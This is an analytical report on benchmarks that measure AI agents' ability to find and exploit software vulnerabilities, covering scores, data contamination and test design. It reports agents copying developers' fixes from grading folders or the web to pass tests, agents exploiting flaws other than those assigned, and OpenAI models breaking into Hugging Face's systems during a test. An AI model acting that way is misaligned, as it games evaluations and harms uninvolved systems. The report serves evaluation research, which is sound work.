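Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score in the first comparison of models, at 17.9%. On a sample of 300 flaws, GPT-5 later scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% on *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%.

The highest scores come from security companies. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026) reports a CyberGym score of 97% in August, compared with 93.2% for the previous leader. Nine days later, Dream (2026) announced a score of 96.6% and called it the highest ever recorded. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that by November, both open and closed models often scored above 80% on CyberGym and similar benchmarks.

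These results are not all comparable, because Trend Micro's system combines seven models from four companies. Different models solve different tasks, so combining them helps. In the first comparison, 27.2% of the flaws were solved by at least one of the 11 models, but the best single model solved only 17.9%.

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that small differences near the top no longer mean much. Some of the remaining failures come from the test, such as descriptions that don't match the patch, so moving from 90% to 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst is a security company with its own internal benchmark, but its argument is plausible. It also notes that companies still mostly publish Level 1 scores. A score of 97% at Level 1 means that a system can almost always trigger a memory flaw that somebody has already found and described.

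High scores can also hide differences in other skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that the April version of Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The gap was hard to see because scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two.

### Scores by disclosure date

*CyberGym* tested whether models did better on flaws disclosed before their knowledge cutoffs than on those disclosed later. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the disclosure date made no difference.

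| Model | Flaws before cutoff | Flaws after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | 0.77 |

Three of the models show no sign of an advantage on older flaws. GPT-4.1's result is less clear. With only 142 newer flaws, the data fit anything from no drop to a drop of about eight percentage points.

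GPT-4.1 also benefited less from descriptions of newer flaws. It solved five of the 142 newer flaws at Level 0 and eight at Level 1, an increase of 60%, while its success rate on older flaws nearly tripled. Remembering something about a flaw could make its description more useful, but with only five and eight successes on the newer flaws, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Testers can't repeat this check with the newest models. The most recent flaw in CyberGym became public on 21 April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a cutoff in May 2025. Its 51% score, and the higher scores of models with later cutoffs, therefore come entirely from flaws that were public before each model's cutoff.

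*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, has 920 flaws, including some more recent than those in the original. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the flaws from before its training cutoff and 18.8% of those from after it. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

### The 34 previously unknown flaws

Agents working on CyberGym sometimes found flaws that nobody had reported. In 759 cases, an agent's input also crashed the fixed version of the program, so either the input had triggered a different flaw or the fix was incomplete. Of these inputs, 35 still crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted nine new flaws, which had been in the programs for at least 969 days on average. They also found 18 incomplete fixes.

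The other 25 new flaws came from a separate search, in which the researchers ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects without hints. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, from which they confirmed 22. Four of the flaws were found by both models. The introduction to *CyberGym* gives the number of flaws from the benchmark runs as ten instead of nine, but only nine fits the total of 34.

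Most security staff would accept these flaws as zero-days, because the developers did not know of them. Google's service had been testing the same projects, in some cases for years, without reporting the flaws. But the agents showed only that the flaws could crash a program. When the researchers wrote up the results, four of the flaws had CVE numbers and ten had patches. The researchers also conclude that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 in both the benchmark and the search, but a comparison of two models is weak support for that conclusion.

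### When the difference between two settings misleads

Shi and colleagues' results show how much the apparent value of a hint depends on the grader and the budget. In one setting, the agent gets an input that crashes the program and a record of the crash, and must write a patch. In the other, it gets only the code, and must find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. The third column of the table counts a patch for any flaw the agent found, provided the program still passes its developers' tests. The last column counts only patches that also stop the original input from crashing the program.

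| Model and budget per task | Patches the flaw, given the crashing input | Finds and patches any flaw | Finds and patches the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Removing the crashing input lowers GPT-5.4's score by 21 percentage points if any flaw counts, but by 65 points if only the intended flaw does. Counting any flaw makes sense for testing whether an agent could find a way into a program, but not for testing whether it would have found a particular flaw, where only that flaw should count.

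The budget matters almost as much. Withholding the crashing input lowers Opus 4.6's patch rate by 46 points on a $10 budget but only 23 points with no cost limit. The input saves the agent a long search, so it helps most when the budget is too small for one. A large gap between two settings on a small budget may shrink if testers or attackers spend more.

Gaps can also be artificially small. A system that scores 97% with a description can gain at most three percentage points from a patch, however useful the patch would be on harder flaws. Agents that score zero without hints cause the opposite problem. In BountyBench, the custom agents with GPT-4.1 and o3 both found nothing without hints, so each agent's gap equals its score with the full report.

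Comparing scores from different benchmarks is even riskier. Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym with descriptions and 26.2% on CyberGym-E2E without them. This difference does not isolate the effect of the description, because the two benchmarks contain different flaws and the second score also requires a working patch.

Finally, the agent must have received exactly the information that the testers report. Shi and colleagues say that agents in the end-to-end setting get only the code and the tools to build it. Yet in their account of a typical successful run, the agent starts by reading the description of the vulnerability. If some agents had descriptions, their scores would overstate what agents can find without them.

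## What the model may already know

An agent can know about a flaw even if it isn't given a description. The model may have read the CVE record, the patch or an exploit write-up in training, or the agent may find them during the test. Both are forms of contamination, but they need different remedies. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that a model doesn't need to memorise a solution if ordinary commands reveal it in the test environment.

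Suppose testers in 2027 give an agent the vulnerable version of Tern without any hint. A model with a training cutoff in June 2026 may have trained on the CVE record, the patch, the exploit and a bug report from a user whose copy had crashed. An agent with web access can search for Ternworks's advisory. If the testers copied Tern's version history along with its source code, the fix may be a few entries after the version under test. The testers would call this a zero-day setting, but a success might show only that the agent remembered the answer or looked it up.

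### The condition for a clean test

A test is clean if the earliest public trace of the flaw falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the agent cannot retrieve any trace during the test. The condition on dates is

$$\min(t_{\text{report}},\ t_{\text{fix}},\ t_{\text{CVE}},\ t_{\text{exploit}}) > t_{\text{cutoff}}$$

where the four dates on the left are those on which a bug report, the fix, the CVE record, and an exploit or write-up became public.

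Testers often check only the date of the CVE record. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) objects that this assumes nobody published research or an exploit earlier. A fix can also be public before the record. Tern's corrected routine, for example, appears in public source code on 10 March, a week before the CVE record.

| Model's cutoff | Public by then | Clean by CVE date? | Clean by earliest trace? |
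|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| 12 March | The fix | Yes | No |
| 31 March | The fix, the CVE record and an exploit | No | No |

The model with the 12 March cutoff may have trained on the fix. It may have learned nothing from one small change among millions, especially if the change didn't mention security, but the testers can't tell. After a silent fix, the gap could be much longer than a week, because nobody requests a CVE number until somebody notices that the change fixed a vulnerability.

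*JavaVulBench* (2026) uses CVE publication dates to label each test flaw "risky" or "clean" for each model, so it would count Tern's flaw as clean for the model with the 12 March cutoff. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) checks the date of the fix as well as the date of disclosure, which is safer, though a public bug report could still predate both.

Cutoffs are also imprecise, since some developers give only a month and some give no date. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) excludes any CVE published in the cutoff month if the exact day of the cutoff is unknown. A model's release date is a more cautious dividing line, since the released version cannot have trained on anything published later.

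### Looking up the answer during the test

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give three examples of agents finding a real fix. In each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to patch a known flaw using Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent.

In one run, the agent had its default web tools. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' patch. In another run, the agent could read the folder that held the grading files. It found the patch there and made edits identical to the developers'.

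In the remaining example, the bug description mentioned that an earlier bug had come back, so the agent searched the version history for the earlier fix and copied its approach almost line for line. Le and colleagues note that a human developer would do the same. Deleting only the entries after the vulnerable version would not have prevented this, because the useful entry was older. Their standard set-up therefore replaces the whole history with a single entry. They also warn that turning off the search tool isn't enough if the agent can still download pages from the command line.

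Models can score higher on ordinary software bugs when they can look up a project's later history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 repair tasks before and after removing that history. No model improved after the removal. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The original testers had cleaned the history for Python projects but not for projects in other languages.

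The other comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that developers have since fixed. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the history and restricted web access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

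The score depended less on lookups than the 63% suggests. If that figure is a share of the 87.1%, the model retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. It could evidently solve most of those bugs without looking up the fix. Even the 14-point drop may be slightly larger than the effect of losing lookups, since the restrictions also blocked legitimate research.

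None of these tests involved writing exploits, where the effect of prior knowledge should depend on what is public. A finished exploit is as useful to an attacking agent as a finished patch is to a repairing one, but most catalogued flaws have no public exploit.

### How much memorised flaws raise scores

The evidence that models recall individual vulnerabilities from training is much weaker than the evidence that agents look them up. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that test data had leaked, or probably leaked, into training in 47 of them, though there was no direct evidence for 27 of those.

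The same paper measured how much leakage can raise a model's score. Its researchers trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions, with part of the test set added to the training data. They scored the model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses flaws or raises false alarms. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and leaking more raised it almost in proportion. But they trained the model repeatedly on the exact answers, whereas a commercial model may have seen a flaw's record once among trillions of words.

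They then tested seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for memorised material. Each model was given the first half of each of 100 developer notes on code changes and 100 functions, all from a well-known collection of vulnerabilities, and asked to complete them. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model could still remember roughly where a flaw is, which could be all an agent needs.

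Several other studies also found little or no effect:

- Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, compared how eight open models handle familiar and altered inputs. The advantage from memory was unexpectedly low on CVEFixes, a widely used vulnerability dataset.
- Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, examined Linux kernel flaws that looked contaminated. They found that 84% carried no usable signal for memorisation, because the vulnerable function was missing from the other datasets or matched to a different flaw.
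- *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in models' rates of reasoning errors on CVEs collected after the training date.
- *VULPO* (2025) tested models on 31 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, with every fix dated after all the models' cutoffs. The models compared with one another much as they had on older flaws.
- *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* reports that its method, which uses GPT-4o-mini to find the code change that fixed a flaw, still performed well on 25 flaws from after the cutoff.

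These studies mostly concern recognising flaws or fixes, which is easier to test at scale than exploitation. The last two also have very small samples. If a model succeeds on half of 25 new flaws, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so a drop of 10 or 15 points could easily go unnoticed. The first Illinois study has the same problem, with only 11 post-cutoff flaws.

In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on LiveCVEBench, a benchmark of 190 tasks in which agents repair recently disclosed flaws. They split the tasks by each model's release date and found that nearly all models did worse on the later flaws. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the agent frameworks.

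Luo and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to familiarity with the software rather than to memorised patches. Agents took longer to find the right place in the code for later flaws. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 10.3 steps for later flaws and 6.4 for earlier ones. The split by release date partly fits this explanation, because the earlier group includes flaws disclosed between the training cutoff and the release, whose records the model could not have trained on. However, the later flaws may simply be harder.

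A model that knows Tern's code well would have the same advantage when looking for a flaw that nobody has reported, so familiarity with a program is not contamination under the clean-test condition. Removing this advantage would make a test less realistic.

*PentestEval* (2025) shows that comparing results by disclosure date can be misleading. It tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, on separate stages of an attack, and reports no consistent advantage for flaws disclosed before a model's cutoff. That is true across the stages as a whole, but two stages had consistent and opposite results. When the flaws predated the cutoff, all nine models were better at listing a target's likely weaknesses, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but worse at producing working exploits for them, by an average of 0.49.

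Neither difference is a good measure of memory. Memory could explain the advantage in listing weaknesses, but so could the way the flaws were grouped, because the "later" group also contains flaws with no CVE record. The models had to plan searches of public sources such as CVE databases, which would turn up catalogued flaws more often.

There may be too little data on exploitation to measure any effect of prior knowledge. Jang and colleagues built 45 tasks from 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Depending on the model, only one to three of the 40 flaws came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so they decline to calculate success rates before and after it. They also warn that a model may already know a public flaw even if the test withholds the reference proof of concept.

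A better comparison would use two models with different cutoffs. Let $B$ be the flaws that became public between the two cutoffs, and $A$ those that became public after both. If $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the models' success rates, the effect of memory is roughly

$$\big[s_{\text{new}}(B)-s_{\text{old}}(B)\big]-\big[s_{\text{new}}(A)-s_{\text{old}}(A)\big]$$

The newer model is probably more capable, so it should do better on both sets. If it gains much more on $B$, which only it could have trained on, memory is a likely reason. Comparing gains removes some of the distortion from newer flaws being harder, but each set would need at least a hundred or so flaws.

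### Using only recent flaws

The simplest remedy is to test models on flaws disclosed after their training cutoffs, as Anthropic has done with recent patches. But newer models have later cutoffs, so more of the flaws in the test set will predate them. Keeping the old flaws may give newer models an unfair advantage, while replacing them means that scores from different years are for different tasks.

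Replacing flaws also takes a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues spent hours of manual work on each flaw in CVE-Bench. Luo and colleagues automated the process and reduced the time to 48 minutes per flaw on average. However, of the 499 recent flaws that their system reported as reproduced, 187 failed a manual check. Some of these failures still had the fix in the test environment, so replacing flaws to avoid one kind of contamination had introduced the other.

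Recent flaws may also be unrepresentative. Corporate networks often run old software, and *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* points out that a test of only new flaws leaves out the older techniques that work against that software. It suggests randomising details such as usernames, file paths and passwords instead. Jang and colleagues similarly choose a new target address or value for each run. This stops an agent from submitting a memorised answer, but the agent may still remember how the flaw works.

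### Private targets

Testers can also build targets and never publish them. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes 100 private websites and programming interfaces, which it calls labs, based on the operator's own security research. Agents get no source code or hints. To solve a lab, an agent must prove four stages, from the first break-in to completing the attack. A stage is proven only if the lab's own checker observed the action and the agent's record contains proof specific to that copy of the lab. Agents get one retry.

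These were the leading results on 25 November 2026:

| Model | Labs solved, of 100 | Stages proved, of 400 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | $923 |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 | 175 | $399 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 152 | $748 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 | $178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | $194 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 12 | 117 | $24 |

The other 13 ranked models each solved between zero and ten. A score of 22 out of 100 has a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 31%, so the order of the top four means little. The ranking also leaves out 11 of the 31 configurations tested because they refused on safety grounds in more than ten labs, so it may omit the most capable attacker.

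Harder tasks could account for the entire gap between the 22% on BB Arena and the scores above 90% on CyberGym, so the gap doesn't show that memory explains it. Unlike CyberGym, BB Arena withholds the source code and the description, and it requires a complete attack instead of a crash.

According to BB Arena, models can't have trained on its labs. The labs are private, so outsiders can't verify this by looking for earlier public traces of them, and can't check the tasks for mistakes. The labs also become less private with use, because every test of a model that runs on its developer's servers sends part of the lab's contents to that developer. BB Arena's operator also offers labs for training AI. Even if those are different labs, a model trained on them could learn the operator's style, and its score would then overstate how well it does elsewhere.

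### Flaws transplanted into other software

*ZeroDayBench*, from March 2026, transplants known flaws into other programs. The agent has to find and patch each flaw, so the benchmark tests defence rather than exploitation. It has 22 flaws and five levels of information, and each flaw is worth 4.5 percentage points of the score at a given level.

Testers could transplant Tern's flaw by removing the image-size check from a different image converter. No CVE record describes the flaw in that program, and no past fix removes it. The flaw first becomes public in the benchmark, so the test is uncontaminated until the benchmark's tasks enter a model's training data or the agent can find them online.

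The model may still know the original flaw and the unaltered program. The original flaw shows what kind of mistake to look for, so finding the transplant is more like finding a variant than discovering a new kind of flaw. If the converter is open-source, a model that can recall its code may detect a missing check, and an agent with web access could download the official version and compare it with the altered one. This matters a great deal when the task includes patching, because restoring the original lines would repair the flaw. Testers can reduce the problem by transplanting whole new routines or choosing obscure programs, but artificial additions may stand out for other reasons.

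A transplanted flaw is hardly a zero-day under any official definition. Google's and NIST's definitions concern real attacks, and no real attack has used the flaw. The VEP charter's definition comes closest, since the flaw is exploitable and neither the program's vendor nor the public knows of it before the benchmark comes out. But the vendor has nothing to fix, because its product doesn't contain the flaw. TrendAI's definition has the same problem, because although the altered copy is unpatched, no customer runs it and no vendor will patch it.

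The letters in CERT/CC's notation for the vendor's awareness, the fix and its deployment have no clear meaning for such a flaw. "Unseen flaw" would be a more accurate name.

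## Tests that start from a disclosed flaw

An attacker who reads Tern's patch on 17 March only has to exploit the flaw, not find it. Several tests from 2026 put AI agents in roughly the same position. The testers disclose the flaw by giving the agent a patch, a crashing input or both, and measure how often it produces a working exploit.

Two of these tests are the academic benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both published in May. In June, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on recent patches for Firefox and Windows. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave a freely downloadable model the fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped to users.

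| Test | What the agent gets | Defences | What counts as success | Best result when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Description and patch | On | Running its own code in Chrome's V8 engine | 18 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Description and crashing input | Off by default | Reading a protected secret by means of the supplied flaw | 157 of 898 flaws |
| Anthropic, Firefox | Patch, component name and severity rating | JavaScript engine tested outside the browser | Reading a file that the engine should not be able to reach | 8 of 18 patches |
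| Anthropic, Windows | Compiled versions from before and after the patch, and the advisory | On | Going from an ordinary account to full control of the machine | 8 of 21 patches |
| Epoch AI, Firefox | The browser and everything public by release day | On, in the full browser | A web page that steals a file from anyone who visits it | 6 of 6 versions |

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's agents get the source code of V8 as well as the description and the patch, but no crashing input. The target is an ordinary release of V8 with its usual defences, including the V8 sandbox, which is meant to keep a flaw in the engine from exposing the rest of the program's memory.

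The 16 checks fall into five groups. The first four columns below each count the flaws on which an agent passed at least one check in one group, and the last counts the flaws on which it ran code of its own choosing.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
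| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's command-line tool | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first column mostly reflects agents' access to the patch, and Lee and Brumley treat it as a floor. Of the eight public models, four rarely got beyond triggering a flaw, and the other four generally stopped at the sandbox. A larger budget might not have helped them much, because stalled runs had very different numbers of turns left.

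A flaw counts as exploited in these figures if any of three runs succeeded. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws and typically succeeded in two of the three runs on each.

Some reports say Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post for Anthropic, that this figure combines two versions of the test. In the second version, the harness sends the model reminders, such as to submit what it has or to keep going if it stops early. The Decoder mistakenly describes these automated reminders as occasional human hints. With reminders, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws, slightly fewer than without them. The combined total is higher than either result because it counts six attempts at each flaw instead of three. The public leaderboard lists two exploited flaws for GPT-5.5, while the paper reports one.

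The flaws are public, so memory could have helped Mythos Preview. At least one of them, which has a CVE number from 2023, already had public exploits, though these worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that worked nearly every time. According to Lee, quoted by Cheng and colleagues, Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't copy this exploit, but it leaves open whether copying played a part in the other 17 cases.

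Running code in V8 also doesn't give an attacker control of the whole computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to controlling one browser tab. An attacker who wanted the visitor's files would normally still have to get past Chrome's outer defences, a step ExploitBench doesn't test.

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use.

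### ExploitGym

Turning the crashing input that ExploitGym supplies into an exploit can take much more work. In one V8 task, the input crashed only a debug build of the engine and caused a harmless error in the ordinary build. GPT-5.4 still turned it into a working exploit, but could not do so with the defences on.

Given one two-hour attempt at each of the 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. Two hours was too short to measure Mythos Preview's full ability. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, it was still solving new tasks after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 had levelled off within 30 minutes.

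Wang and colleagues ran these tests with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. The scores therefore measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could have got from them.

The test conditions differed slightly between models. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. It's unclear how much the file helped.

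The main results are for programs running without standard defences such as the random placement of code and data in memory. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and retested each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Model and defences | Ordinary applications (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
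| GPT-5.5, off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but part of the drop in successes is probably due to chance. Agents don't succeed every time, so if testers repeat only the successful tasks, the count will fall even if nothing else changes. A model might also have solved some of its failed tasks on another try. Repeating the successful tasks with the defences still off would show how much of the drop the defences caused.

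With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 9% of ExploitGym's V8 flaws but 44% of ExploitBench's. ExploitBench gave it the patch and three runs, while ExploitGym gave it a crashing input and, in effect, required it to succeed twice in a row. The flaws differ too. Many of ExploitGym's came from automated testing, and agents did worse on these than on flaws that people had reported. The two percentages therefore don't show whether a patch is more useful than a crashing input.

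Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, since some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the agents together, including those in the six-hour test, exploited 239 flaws. One advantage of the benchmark is that many tasks have no known exploit for a model to have memorised. Some of the kernel tasks are an exception, because they come from a Google programme that collects working exploits with detailed write-ups.

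### When agents use a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured the protected secret (the "flag") in 226 ExploitGym tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 210. But 69 of Mythos Preview's captures and 90 of GPT-5.5's didn't count as successes, because the agent had used a flaw other than the one it was given.

Wang and colleagues read the attempts and found two patterns. More often, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. In rarer cases, it concluded that the supplied flaw could not be exploited and looked for another by reading the source code or, a few times, by running the program on many generated inputs.

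Suppose one of the tasks is built on the January 2026 version of Tern. The agent gets the damaged image but takes over the server through the similar mistake in the thumbnail routine. By the time of the test, three things could be true of the thumbnail flaw:

- Ternworks has disclosed and patched it, so it is an n-day, and the agent may have read about it in training.
- A programmer removed it in a later version without anyone recognising it as a security problem.
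- It is still in the current version and nobody has reported it, so it is a zero-day.

ExploitGym's results don't separate these cases. The tasks use old versions of software, which contain many flaws that developers have since fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may already know of some of these flaws. In CyberGym, fewer than 5% of the inputs that crashed the supposedly fixed version of a program also crashed the latest one. If ExploitGym's unintended flaws are similar, few of the 69 and 90 are zero-days.

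The flag counts are therefore hard to label. As a "one-day" score, 226 is too high, because the agent captured 69 of those flags without using the flaw in its instructions. Those 69 captures resemble zero-day results, since the agent used other flaws that nobody had described to it. However, the testers didn't set out to measure that and didn't control for what the model already knew. The choice of count also affects the comparison between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% in intended successes but by only 8% in flags.

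Separating the two kinds of capture depends on AI judges, which Lee and Brumley distrust. Wang and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge's two errors were to accept exploits for unrelated flaws, of which the comparison included 28. Both judges assessed most attempts, and people settled disagreements, but the Claude judge alone assessed the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it accepted two in every 28 unrelated exploits there too, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be unintended, too few to change its rank.

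An agent trying to capture a flag may also attack systems other than its target. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test on ExploitGym in July 2026.

### Newer scores and what they count

Scores on both benchmarks have risen since May. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to a limited group of customers on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If that score covers the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 435 flaws, far more than all the agents in May combined.

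The figure is hard to compare in detail with the earlier ones. No whole number of tasks out of 898 rounds to 48.5%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or used only some of the tasks. Bot Mutiny doesn't mention the time limit, the number of attempts or whether the defences were on. It also describes ExploitGym as OpenAI's own evaluation, although academic researchers designed it, with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

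OpenAI also reported reproduced and exploited flaws separately. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same harness.

For ExploitBench, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model a score of 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 a score of 78.0%. It would be natural to read this as the share of flaws that each model exploited. But the percentage on ExploitBench's leaderboard, as Epoch AI explains, is the average share of the 16 checks that a model passes:

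$$\text{mean capability} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\text{checks passed in run } r}{16}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. The three easiest groups contain nine of the 16 checks. An agent that passed those nine on every flaw, and never got past the sandbox, would score 56% without producing a single working exploit. Mythos Preview's average in May was 9.55 checks, or 60%, although it ran its own code on only 44% of the flaws.

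If Z.ai used this measure, GLM-5.3 is a little behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic found much the same when it compared the two models in September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's safeguards were also easy to bypass. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release partly because it was good at building exploits, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

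### Anthropic's n-day study

Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly a model could turn a new patch into an exploit, using 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. The agent received the source code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written to check the fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

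In the first stage, agents had to write an input that crashed the old version but not the new one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches within about three hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did it for 11 and Opus 4.5 for only two. In the second stage, agents started from a crashing input and tried to build an exploit. The exploit had to read a secret file on the old version and fail on the new one, which rules out exploits that use the kind of unintended flaws that complicate ExploitGym's results. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

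Each model had three attempts at each stage. Xiao and colleagues also gave the three strongest models 50 attempts per patch to produce a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each.

Mozilla typically publishes a fix in Firefox's source code before it ships the corrected browser, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour. An attacker who had started when the fix for that bug appeared would have had an exploit 18 days before the release of Firefox 148. But the exploit would not have been enough to take over a user's computer, because the agents attacked only the engine and not the whole browser.

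The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account gain full control. All date from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested. Windows is closed-source, so the agent worked from the compiled files before and after each patch, a list of the functions that had changed, an approximate reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's advisory. It could test its attempts on a live copy of Windows Server.

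| Model | Crashed Windows | Gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 |

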